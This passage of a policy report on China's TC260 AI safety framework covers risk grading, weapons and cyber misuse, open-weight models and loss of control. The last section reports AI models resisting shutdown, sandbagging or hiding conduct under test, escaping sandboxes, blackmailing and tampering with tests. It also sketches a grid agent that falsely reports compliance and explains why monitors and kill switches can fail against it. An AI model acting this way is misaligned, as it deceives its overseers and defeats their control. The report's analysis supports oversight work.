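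Jia and colleagues come closer to ranking the risks themselves. They break down real security cases with the help of AI and human experts, then sort the main types of risk into high, medium and low. Their method adapts DREAD, a scoring system from computer security whose criteria include the damage an attack would do and how easy it would be to carry out. The method suits the poisoned chatbot well, but it would be much harder to apply to falling demand for labour, which has no attacker and no single moment of failure.

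## How risks are graded

In version 2.0, TC260 added an appendix on grading the risk of AI applications on a five-level scale. Version 1.0 had contained only the concept of grading AI systems, according to SESEC. *Tiered Governance of Artificial Intelligence under the Risk-reduction Principle* (2024), a Chinese article, found that the idea of graded governance was taking shape in China as a whole but that concrete rules were still missing. It recommended learning from the European Union's AI Act, under which a company's duties grow with the risk.

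### Three factors and five levels

The grader considers the setting in which people use the application, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The setting largely determines how much harm a mistake can do. For example, a fact invented by a chatbot can do much more harm in an operating theatre than in a video game. A more capable and independent application can do more before anyone steps in, and a mistake in a widely used application reaches more people.

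SESEC translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. It gives no thresholds between them, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money lost. Sheehan and Singer found the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that the drafters want sector regulators to adapt it. A health regulator and a banking regulator could therefore set the boundary between "considerable" and "major" in different places.

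Under TC260's second governing principle, the level should then determine how strong the safeguards are. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, defining tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards and responses apply at each level. A company that picks its safeguards after learning its grade may settle for whatever it has already built. TC260's principle calls for more protection at higher risk but doesn't specify the safeguards for any level.

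Accounts differ on how much version 3.0 changed risk grading. 央广网 reports more emphasis on it. The release notice on 新华网 mentions updated risk classes and countermeasures but not grading. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0 did mention "exploring risk grading methods", in Geopolitechs' translation. Version 2.0 already had the five levels, and Geopolitechs lists sector-specific grading among that version's measures, but OhmyNews presents the five levels and the detailed rules for each sector as additions in version 3.0. Version 3.0 probably gave grading more weight without redesigning it.

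### The draft standard

Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the appendix into a formal standard, according to Sheehan and Singer. Its secretariat published a draft for comment on 15 July 2026. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) gives the Chinese title as 人工智能应用安全分类分级方法, which again contains the word *anquan*.

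The fullest English account is China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). The draft applies to developers and operators when they classify and grade AI applications, which suggests that companies will do the first grading themselves. They begin by identifying the types of risk from three aspects of the application:

- **Setting:** the sector and context, such as finance, healthcare or education.
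- **Task:** for example, generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously.
- **Intelligence:** how capable and how autonomous the system is.

For this step, an appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The grader then estimates how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and assigns one of five levels. China Briefing gives these as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major, which appear to be the framework's five levels translated differently. If more than one level could apply, the highest becomes the overall grade.

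The draft's criteria differ slightly from the framework's. "Task" is new, and scale is not one of the three aspects, although it could still be considered under likelihood or severity. The five domains also predate version 3.0's separate headings for agents and embodied AI. A company that builds a delivery robot would find it under one heading in the framework, but would have to look for its risks in several domains of the draft.

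The closing date for comments is uncertain. China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month consultation unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, gives the same date and the status "in consultation". But 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication, so 2027 may be an error that one source copied from the other. If so, the consultation has closed and TC260 is working through the comments. Either way, the standard is almost certainly still a draft, and its criteria could change.

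TC260 is preparing more detailed rules for individual sectors. In January 2026 it issued a draft guide to the general principles of AI application security, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). A statistics centre of the National Health Commission and two large state banks helped draft it. China Briefing reports that in July TC260 sought participants to write documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

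### Grading a triage assistant

A hospital triage assistant reads a patient's symptoms and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. In the first case, one clinic uses it for 50 patients a day, and a nurse confirms every suggestion. In the second, hospitals across the country and people at home with a phone app use the same software a total of ten million times a year.

The table follows the steps of the draft standard. The grades are one reasonable judgement, not an official result.

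| Step | One clinic | Ten million consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Healthcare | Healthcare |
| Task | Supports a nurse's decision | Supports a decision in hospitals; at home, often replaces it |
| Intelligence | Narrow ability, little autonomy | Same ability, more autonomy where no nurse checks |
| Worst risk | A patient with a heart attack waits too long | The same, in many places at once |
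| Likelihood | About two dangerous errors a year, some of which the nurse catches | About 1,000 dangerous errors a year, with fewer people to catch them |
| Severity | A death | Many deaths |
| Level | Considerable | Major |

The likelihood row is based on an assumption that the assistant badly underestimates a patient's condition once in every 10,000 consultations. With about 18,000 patients a year, the clinic would see roughly two such errors annually. The assistant creates other risks, such as a leak of medical records or worse advice for patients who describe their symptoms in a dialect. A grader might rate both as moderate, but under the strictest-level rule, the risk of a missed heart attack would still determine the overall grade.

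Scale does more than multiply the number of errors. A faulty update could make the assistant misread chest pain in every hospital on the same morning, and emergency departments couldn't send patients elsewhere because the other hospitals would have the same fault. This is a good reason to put the national service a full level above the clinic, even though the software is identical.

The safeguards should then match the risk level. The clinic might need only the nurse's confirmation, a record of her corrections and an easy way to switch the assistant off. The national service would need more, such as independent tests before each update, release to a few hospitals at a time and a way to carry on without the software.

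### Where the grader has to guess

The grades in the table depend on choices that another grader could make differently, most importantly whether to measure severity as harm to one patient or total harm to all patients. If severity is measured per patient, the worst outcome for either product is one death, and the error rate is the same or only slightly higher without a nurse. Both products could then get the same grade, and the framework's third factor would have no effect. The table counts total harm because TC260 lists scale as a factor in the framework, but China Briefing's account of the draft does not settle which measure to use.

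Scale is hard to measure. A grader could count patients, consultations or hospitals, but none of these counts would include a doctor who quietly uses the assistant on her own phone in a hospital that never bought it. Li, Qi and Fang, in *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found this informal spread important when they tested their assessment method on a clinical assistant. They also consider how far users accept the system's output. If the clinic's nurse approves every suggestion without reading it, her check adds little, and the first case is closer to the second than it appears in the table.

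The error rate of one in 10,000 was an assumption, and a real grader would often have little better evidence. A new product has no accident record, and trials in one hospital may not show how it performs in another with older patients. The company also has a reason to choose an optimistic figure if a higher grade means more expensive safeguards. The third-party checks and regulatory spot checks that Li Yangchun described would make it harder for the company to do so, provided the checkers have their own data.

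It is also unclear when the clinic's product becomes the national one. It may gain a few hospitals every month with no single change that would prompt a new grade. Li Yangchun said that the content and scope of testing should change as the technology does, and it would help if regulators applied the same idea to growth in use. A sector document could solve the problem more simply by setting the number of patients at which a company must regrade its product.

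The list of factors may be incomplete. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, TC260 ends it with *deng* (等), which can mean "and so on" or merely close a list. A grader could argue that the principle allows a fourth factor, such as whether the harm is reversible. Jia and colleagues describe the existing schemes for classifying and grading the risks of language models as fragmented. Because the principle leaves so much open, two careful graders could easily disagree about the same hospital.

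### Dangerous models without an application

These gaps all concern products that people already use or soon will, but a developer may have a dangerous model well before that stage. A model still in the laboratory has no customers and no obvious setting, so two of the three factors would point to a low grade, or the developer might not grade it at all.

TC260's own text supports this objection. In the boxed case about models that broke out of a test environment, the harm occurred before any release, when only testers were using the models. Open-weight models raise a related problem because the developer must decide whether to release a model without knowing what applications other people will build with it. A high grade for one of those applications would come too late to affect that decision.

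Other schemes grade the model itself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. Both depend on what the model can do, so a model could cross a yellow line before it has any customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists similar schemes from developers elsewhere. The American company xAI bases its thresholds on scores in public tests of dangerous capabilities, and another developer's framework rules out deployment when the risk is high.

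These schemes have the opposite weakness. They would give the triage assistant the same grade whether it served one clinic or the whole country, because the model is the same. A regulator needs to know both how powerful a model is and what it does, though OhmyNews describes the first as an American concern and the second as what China regulates.

In the draft standard, the "level of intelligence" factor describes an application. It seems to take some account of the model's power, and under the strictest-level rule a grader might give a very capable system a high grade for its intelligence alone. But the grader would still begin too late, with the application rather than the model. General ability is also a poor measure of danger. A less capable model that has a lot of knowledge about attacking power stations may be more dangerous than a more capable one that doesn't.

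A Chinese guidance document for consumer devices grades products by their intelligence, so a higher rating does not mean a product is more dangerous. According to etnet's *AI終端智能化分級國標出爐* (2026), the scale runs from L1, for phones, glasses and other products that only respond, to L4, for those that collaborate with the user. The document leaves the details of L4 for a later revision, so the scale is least precise at the level that would matter most for the strongest models.

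The factor would answer the objection only if developers had to apply it to the model itself, before the first risky test and again before release. It would also have to measure specific dangers instead of general ability. Even then, a model that hid its abilities during testing could get too low a grade. The Shanghai scheme has the same problem because it also relies on measured capability. The draft covers only applications, but TC260 could add a separate grade for models before it issues the final standard.

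## Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, and the risks of open models

A model that can help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network is dangerous even before anyone builds a product on it. TC260's framework has covered weapons and cyberattacks since version 1.0. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 also address open-weight models, which make both dangers harder to contain.

### Weapons knowledge

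Version 1.0 covered weapons in a single entry, on the misuse of "dual-use" items and technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The entry also covered cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws. TC260 attributed all of these risks to users' improper use or abuse of AI.

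In version 2.0, TC260 attributed part of the risk to the model itself. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here the phrase refers to knowledge reaching the wrong people, whereas elsewhere in the framework "loss of control" usually means AI escaping human direction. China Daily (2025) explains that developers train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about such weapons. A developer who collects chemistry textbooks, patents and journal articles will include some of it unintentionally. Sheehan and Singer consider the framework's discussion perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

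TC260 also named retrieval-augmented generation as a way extremists and terrorists might obtain the knowledge. In this technique, a system searches for documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. The model can then explain a dangerous method found in the documents, or combine steps from several papers, even if it hadn't learned the method in training.

In a related Version 3.0 entry on data handling, TC260 writes that knowledge and sensitive information from the training data are hidden in a model's parameters, and that leading questions or attacks may extract them if the model has not "forgotten" them. The entry is about leaks of data and personal information, but weapons knowledge could leak in the same way.

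A State Council white paper on arms control from November 2025 describes the risks involving both AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention AI. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemicals that China co-hosted with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

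### Filtering the training data

One of TC260's countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This measure was already in version 1.0, before the warning it now accompanies was added, but that version's closing table paired it with improper training data and data leaks. For weapons misuse, the table instead listed removing functions that people might abuse and tracing the end use of AI systems.

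Filtering training data is attractive because a model can't reveal what it never learned. Most other safeguards train a finished model to refuse certain requests, so the knowledge is still there for anyone who gets past the refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to select which of these to drop. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on up to 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text about biological threats.

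The filtered models held up well through as many as 10,000 training steps, while earlier methods, applied after the main training, rarely survived more than a few dozen. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering does little to prevent misuse through retrieval, which TC260 singled out in version 2.0.

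The experiment's findings may also not hold for larger models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which no developer would want to remove. The experiment measured knowledge of biology, so it is weak evidence about nuclear or chemical weapons. Answering questions correctly is also a long way from producing a pathogen in a laboratory.

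The evidence still supports TC260's choice of measure, particularly for open-weight models, because the protection remains after someone downloads the files. Other measures are also needed.

### Cyberattacks in version 3.0

Version 3.0 has a separate heading for AI's impact on cybersecurity, with three entries. The first covers the spread of attack skills. TC260 writes that attackers can carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that they might build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. Attacks would then become larger, more persistent and harder to detect.

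Chinese tests suggest that AI models reduce the skill needed for a cyberattack. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published its assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. When the testers asked them to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

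An attacker with working code still has to get it past a network's defences. *PACEbench*, by researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions, tested seven leading models on more realistic targets. The models exploited some simple flaws, but none got past real defences such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in practice.

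That conclusion quickly became outdated. Anthropic later announced that it had used its Mythos model to find longstanding vulnerabilities, including some in OpenBSD, a widely used operating system. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that this also took a skilled team and a great deal of computing power. An amateur with the same model would probably achieve much less.

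The second entry is about defences that fail to keep up with AI-enabled attacks. An antivirus program, for example, may recognise a malicious file because it resembles one already in its database. If AI can rewrite the file for every victim and change tactics when blocked, the database becomes much less useful. TC260 calls this a risk of "structural failure" (结构性失效), which implies that adding more samples would not be enough.

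The third entry describes an agent that is given a legitimate task but breaks the rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and breaks into another system. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. In an accompanying box, it explains that developers now let agents use networks, run programs and handle files. If the limits on the model, its isolation and the monitoring are all inadequate, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations.

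Such an incident occurred shortly before TC260 published version 3.0. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. This kind of attack is especially hard for the victim to foresee. A bank can guess why a criminal gang would target it, but it has no reason to expect an attack from an agent trying to finish someone else's assignment.

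### What changes when the weights are public

TC260 warned in version 2.0 of deliberate misuse as well as the spread of flaws to derived models. It said that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has made a similar argument about biological weapons, warning that fine-tuned models without their safety features make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

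TC260's countermeasure in version 2.0 was stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. An assessment may help a hospital that downloads a model with a hidden flaw, but it does nothing about a criminal who changes the model on purpose and has no interest in testing it for safety.

In version 3.0, TC260 lists two problems together: safeguards on open models can be removed, and those on closed models are opaque. It does not say which is worse, but the second is easier for a government to correct. A regulator can order a company to open a closed model to auditors, but it cannot recall open model files that thousands of people have already copied. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models in several jurisdictions, says that current governance frameworks are not equipped for these risks and that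 developers have no commonly adopted standards.

The table compares how four safeguards work in the two cases.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Keeps knowledge out of the model, but not out of documents it looks up | The same, unless someone trains the model at length on the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | Works until a user finds a way around it | Anyone with the files and some skill can remove it |
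| Tracing end use | The developer can monitor accounts and requests | The developer usually can't see who runs the model |
| Repairing a flaw | One update reaches every user | Old copies keep the flaw |

### Does support for open models undercut the warnings?

China's leaders have encouraged open models while TC260 has described their dangers. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July.

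The DT Next opinion piece *Risk and reward* argues that if Chinese leaders were seriously worried about hackers and bioweapons, they would hardly let a company give away a model close to the best American ones. It says American officials and companies treat the most capable models rather like nuclear weapons, while China treats them like nuclear energy, as a technology to share and sell.

Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or conduct offensive operations. He also believes that the Chinese government could have stopped the model's release, and reasonably concludes that officials judged the risk acceptable.

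But accepting the risk of one model does not mean dismissing the risk altogether. In the same speech, Xi called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. Such rules suggest that at least some officials take the warnings seriously.

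Chinese experts have also given reasons why the danger may still be tolerable. An engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang (2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*) that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. The United States does, but it already has stronger models. The engineer works for a company that releases open models, and the argument does not account for the damage that a smaller operation on rented machines could do abroad.

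A better argument is that officials might have time to block a dangerous release. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American developers will probably encounter new dangers first, because people in Silicon Valley think the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind. This argument works for dangers that show up quickly, such as a wave of automated break-ins, but less well for a weapons plot that takes a year to come to light, since the Chinese equivalent of the model used in the plot could be public by then.

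### The case for openness

The official case for openness is partly about independence. Cheung and Wang explain that government offices, banks and the military can run an open-weight model offline and adapt it to classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Open models also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to a model when they have its parameters. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power, and publishing models lets developers around the world help improve them.

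In version 1.0, TC260 recommended releasing AI technologies under open-source terms as a safety measure to strengthen the supply chain. An open model can therefore reduce one of the inherent risks listed in the framework, the loss of foreign software, while increasing the risk of misuse.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that openness made the company better known and was its only way into the American market, where customers would not accept its hosted service. His account suggests that many firms would publish their weights even without encouragement from Beijing.

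The most direct response to the warnings about cyberattacks is that open models also help defenders, who can inspect them, adapt them and run them on confidential evidence. According to the Reuters report, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Outside China, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed an open letter in support of open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* summarises the reasoning that bad actors will get hold of open models anyway, so others should be able to use them to defend themselves.

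The Hugging Face case shows that restrictions on closed models can hinder defenders, but it doesn't show that publishing weights is the only remedy. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos to strengthen their defences, and a similar arrangement could serve investigators. It would still exclude a small company or foreign government that Anthropic did not trust, and an open model may be the only capable one available to them. The defensive argument for open models is also much weaker for biological weapons, because a hospital can't protect its patients from a new pathogen as quickly as a software company can fix a flaw.

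### Limits under discussion

Some Chinese scholars want to keep most models open and restrict the most dangerous. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li proposes a "negative list" barring developers from publishing weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

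On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the danger that malicious groups might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The consultation ends on 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

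Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the draft would ban outright the export of AI with strong cyberattack abilities, such as a high success rate in producing and running malicious code or in escaping from sandboxes. None of the four AI bans Colville lists concerns knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. This suggests that the ministries have acted more on the framework's warning about cyberattacks than on its warning about weapons.

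Other frontier models would need an export licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives three thresholds, any of which would be enough: training with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking on measures such as performance or use. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second.

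The draft exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, the opposite of what a safety measure should encourage. The ministries also plan automatic licences for some open-source exports, and Colville asks whether the system will really control exports or do little more than add paperwork.

It is unclear whether uploading a model's weights counts as an export. The interim registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to open-source releases. If uploading does count, officials could examine a model before anyone downloads it, while they can still prevent its spread.

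## Loss of human control

TC260 has warned since version 1.0 that people could lose control of AI, but it hasn't always meant the same thing by this. The Chinese word *shikong* (失控) is as vague as the English phrase. Chinese writers had not yet defined it for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University. In ordinary use, it can mean that a thing no longer follows its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. The first can happen without the second, as when a program breaks a rule but its operator can still switch it off.

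### Three meanings

Version 1.0 describes loss of control as a future scenario in which an AI system obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. TC260 said only that nobody could rule this out, The Standard reports. Version 2.0 added a trigger to this scenario, a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which the AI could end up "vying with humanity for control", in the English that Jiang quotes.

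Most steps in this scenario would make the next one easier. A system with its own money and computing power would no longer depend on its owner, and copies of it would make it hard to switch off. Self-awareness is the exception, because a system could do everything else on the list without being aware of anything. There is also no agreed test for self-awareness, so a regulator who waited for proof of it might wait until the other steps had happened.

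The appendix on trustworthy AI in version 2.0 contains a more practical meaning of loss of control. Its official English, which Sheehan and Singer quote, calls for a control system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". On this reading, people lose control when they can no longer overrule a system, which can happen even if AI doesn't suddenly become much more intelligent or seek power. A port that has let software schedule its cranes for ten years may have nobody left who can do the job by hand, so it couldn't reject the software's decisions without closing.

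Version 3.0 adds a third meaning of loss of control, in which a model breaks rules to finish a task that someone gave it. The entry is called "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 still lists escape among the derivative risks.

*Shikong* therefore covers both a model that cheats in a test and a machine that competes with humanity for power. Other organisations separate such cases by degree. A report in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A similar scale would help readers of the framework, because the evidence for the third meaning of *shikong* is much better than for the first.

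### Behaviour that departs from expectations

Version 3.0 classes loss of human control as an inherent risk, among the flaws of models. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a task or goal may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may even deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

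The scenario in version 1.0 also included obtaining outside resources, which TC260 presented as something a future AI might do. Version 3.0 lists it among the defects a developer should expect in a model. The new entry doesn't mention self-awareness or a desire for power, and the behavior it describes requires only that a rule stand between the model and its goal.

Ordinary training can produce this behaviour. Developers often reward a model for completing tasks, and they may check the result more carefully than the method. If a model earns the same reward for tampering with a program's tests as for fixing the code so that it passes them, training may reinforce the tampering. Training can similarly lead a model to resist shutdown, even without anything like a wish to survive, because a model that has been switched off can't finish its task.

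A box beside the entry describes three kinds of reported cases. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and changed or disabled the mechanism meant to shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, which led to a more favourable result. In the third kind, models trying to improve their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems. TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports and doesn't name the models or their developers.

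The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank, had already collected similar findings in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), published in January. The report cites experiments by the American group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model evaded shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, despite instructions to allow it. It also cites a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, and a study that found some models behaved more safely when tested than in realistic use.

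These figures come from artificial situations, so they don't show how often a deployed model would resist its operator. The 7% rate is still worrying, because a shutdown command should work every time. An operator who gives one is probably already dealing with a problem.

The third kind of case closely matches the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test. China's Ministry of State Security (2026) reported in a public notice on 5 August, *AI开始“自己做决定”*, that the testers had switched off some of the safety restrictions to find the limits of the model's ability. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the products people normally use, which keep those restrictions, but it is good evidence that isolation can fail, since the victim was a real company that had no part in the test.

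TC260 concludes that the cases in the box raise doubts about whether people can control a system's operation, whether they can interrupt it, and whether safety tests are valid. The doubt about tests is the biggest problem for the framework, because its risk grading and three-layer assessment system both rely on them. If a model can recognise a test, a good result may show only that it behaves well during tests.

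### AI that improves AI

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system does some of the work of building its successor, which then does more of the work on the next one. This process could cause the leap in intelligence that version 2.0 left unexplained.

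The danger for control is mainly that safety reviews may not keep up with development. Suppose the first generation of a model takes twelve months to develop, and each later generation takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The second takes eight months and the third just over five. If each safety review takes six months, the review of the first generation ends before the second is ready, but the review of the second is still under way when the third is ready. Chip shortages or slow experiments might stop the acceleration later, but the reviews would already have fallen behind.

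Faster development also makes earlier safety work less reliable. A shutdown mechanism that worked on one model may fail on a more capable successor, and a model that hides its behaviour might pass that tendency on to a successor it helps train. TC260 calls for vigilance about the pace of development but doesn't specify in the preface what pace would be too fast. Recursive self-improvement also has no separate entry in the list of inherent risks, so a developer using the list as a checklist could miss it.

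### Final decisions, circuit breakers and one-click control

Besides leaving the final decision to humans, version 2.0 suggested "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, as Sheehan and Singer quote it. A circuit breaker normally means a mechanism that automatically cuts a system off when a measurement passes a limit. One-click control lets a person stop the system with a single command.

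Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to balance the supply of electricity with demand, and judges its performance by cost. The agent finds that it can save money by keeping fewer power stations in reserve than the rules require. It does so, and falsely reports that it is keeping the required number.

An engineer who approves the agent's plan every morning has the final decision. But this gives her control only if the important choices reach her, she has time to check them and what she reads is true. Here, the agent doesn't follow the plan she approves, and it conceals this. Her approval can't protect against such concealment unless she has another source of information, such as reserve figures that come directly from the power stations.

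A circuit breaker could disconnect the agent whenever the reserve falls below the legal minimum. This works only if someone chose the right measurement in advance and the agent can't alter it. If the agent hides a shortfall, a breaker that relies on the agent's own reports will never trip, but one that uses meters at the power stations will. A well-designed breaker can therefore work against a system that conceals its behaviour. But it can't stop a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure. It may also act too late to prevent permanent damage, for example after the agent has sent confidential data outside the company.

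One-click control depends on the most assumptions. The engineer has to know that something is wrong, the command has to reach the agent, and no copy can be running elsewhere. If the agent conceals a problem, the engineer sees normal reports and has no reason to press the button. The command can also fail if a model can change the mechanism meant to stop it, as the shutdown cases in TC260's box show. The company could reduce this risk by letting staff withdraw the agent's access or cut the power to its machines through controls that the agent can't reach.

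If nobody at the company can still balance the grid by hand, shutting down the agent may itself cause a blackout. The port with automated cranes has the same problem. A shutdown button is useful only if the company also keeps trained staff or a simpler backup system, which costs money every year even if the company never needs them.

The three measures can limit what a deceptive system does, but none reveals the deception. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology lists several methods that might reveal it, mostly from Western companies and research groups. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under test or in real use, which makes it harder for the model to behave well only when tested. They can disguise a check for hidden abilities as a routine task. They can also monitor both the model's answer and the reasoning it writes before answering.

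These methods are useful but may stop working. A more capable model could learn to recognise the disguised tasks, and its written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. The power company would be safer if it assumed that the tests will miss some deception and placed its meters and switches where the agent can't reach them.

### How Chinese experts and officials rank the risk

Hong Yanqing considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer quote his view that it brought "existential risks", including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, into policy considerations. According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun included humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability, in the bottom line that the framework is meant to guard.

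Both men were explaining a new official document to the public, so they were unlikely to call any part of it unimportant. Their comments show that they took the risk seriously enough to single it out, but not whether either would put additional funding toward it rather than toward preventing fraud.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology did rank loss of control, in a separate report of November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the academy ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in some industries a medium priority. It rated self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) medium to low, because it thought the harm would be very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology was immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring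 and technical preparation.

The result depends heavily on how someone combines the criteria. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people has the same expected number of deaths as a certain accident that kills 100,000. A planner who multiplied severity by likelihood might therefore put loss of control near the top. Treating immaturity as a reason for low priority is also questionable, because some safeguards take years to develop and must be ready before the technology is.

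The academy's ranking applies to the first meaning of loss of control, a future system that becomes self-aware, and much less to models that break rules to finish a task. Under the academy's method, severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems deserve high priority. The July break-in is a good reason to count this rule-breaking among them, at least for models with access to outside networks. The academy published the ranking about eight months before the break-in, so its view may have changed.

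On 1 September 2026, after the incident, Wang Lihong of the CAC listed five security challenges. Global Times reports that the second included the risk of advanced models losing control. Wang cited recent cases at several technology companies in which models had bypassed their sandboxes during safety tests and gained access to real systems. The Standard reports that Wang called for particular vigilance about this.

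Wang may not have meant the list as a ranking. But Wang described something that had already happened, in a warning about AI's ability to find weaknesses in computer systems. This is the third meaning of loss of control, and Wang treated it as a cybersecurity problem, as might be expected of a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau.

Some Chinese experts want much stronger measures. AI Safety in China describes a November 2025 report from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The committee, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, warned that people could lose control of AI as it approaches superintelligence. It proposed international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models from use.

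Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. He wanted strict conditions on the use of this power to prevent abuse. Unlike a shutdown button, it could stop a model that was still being developed.

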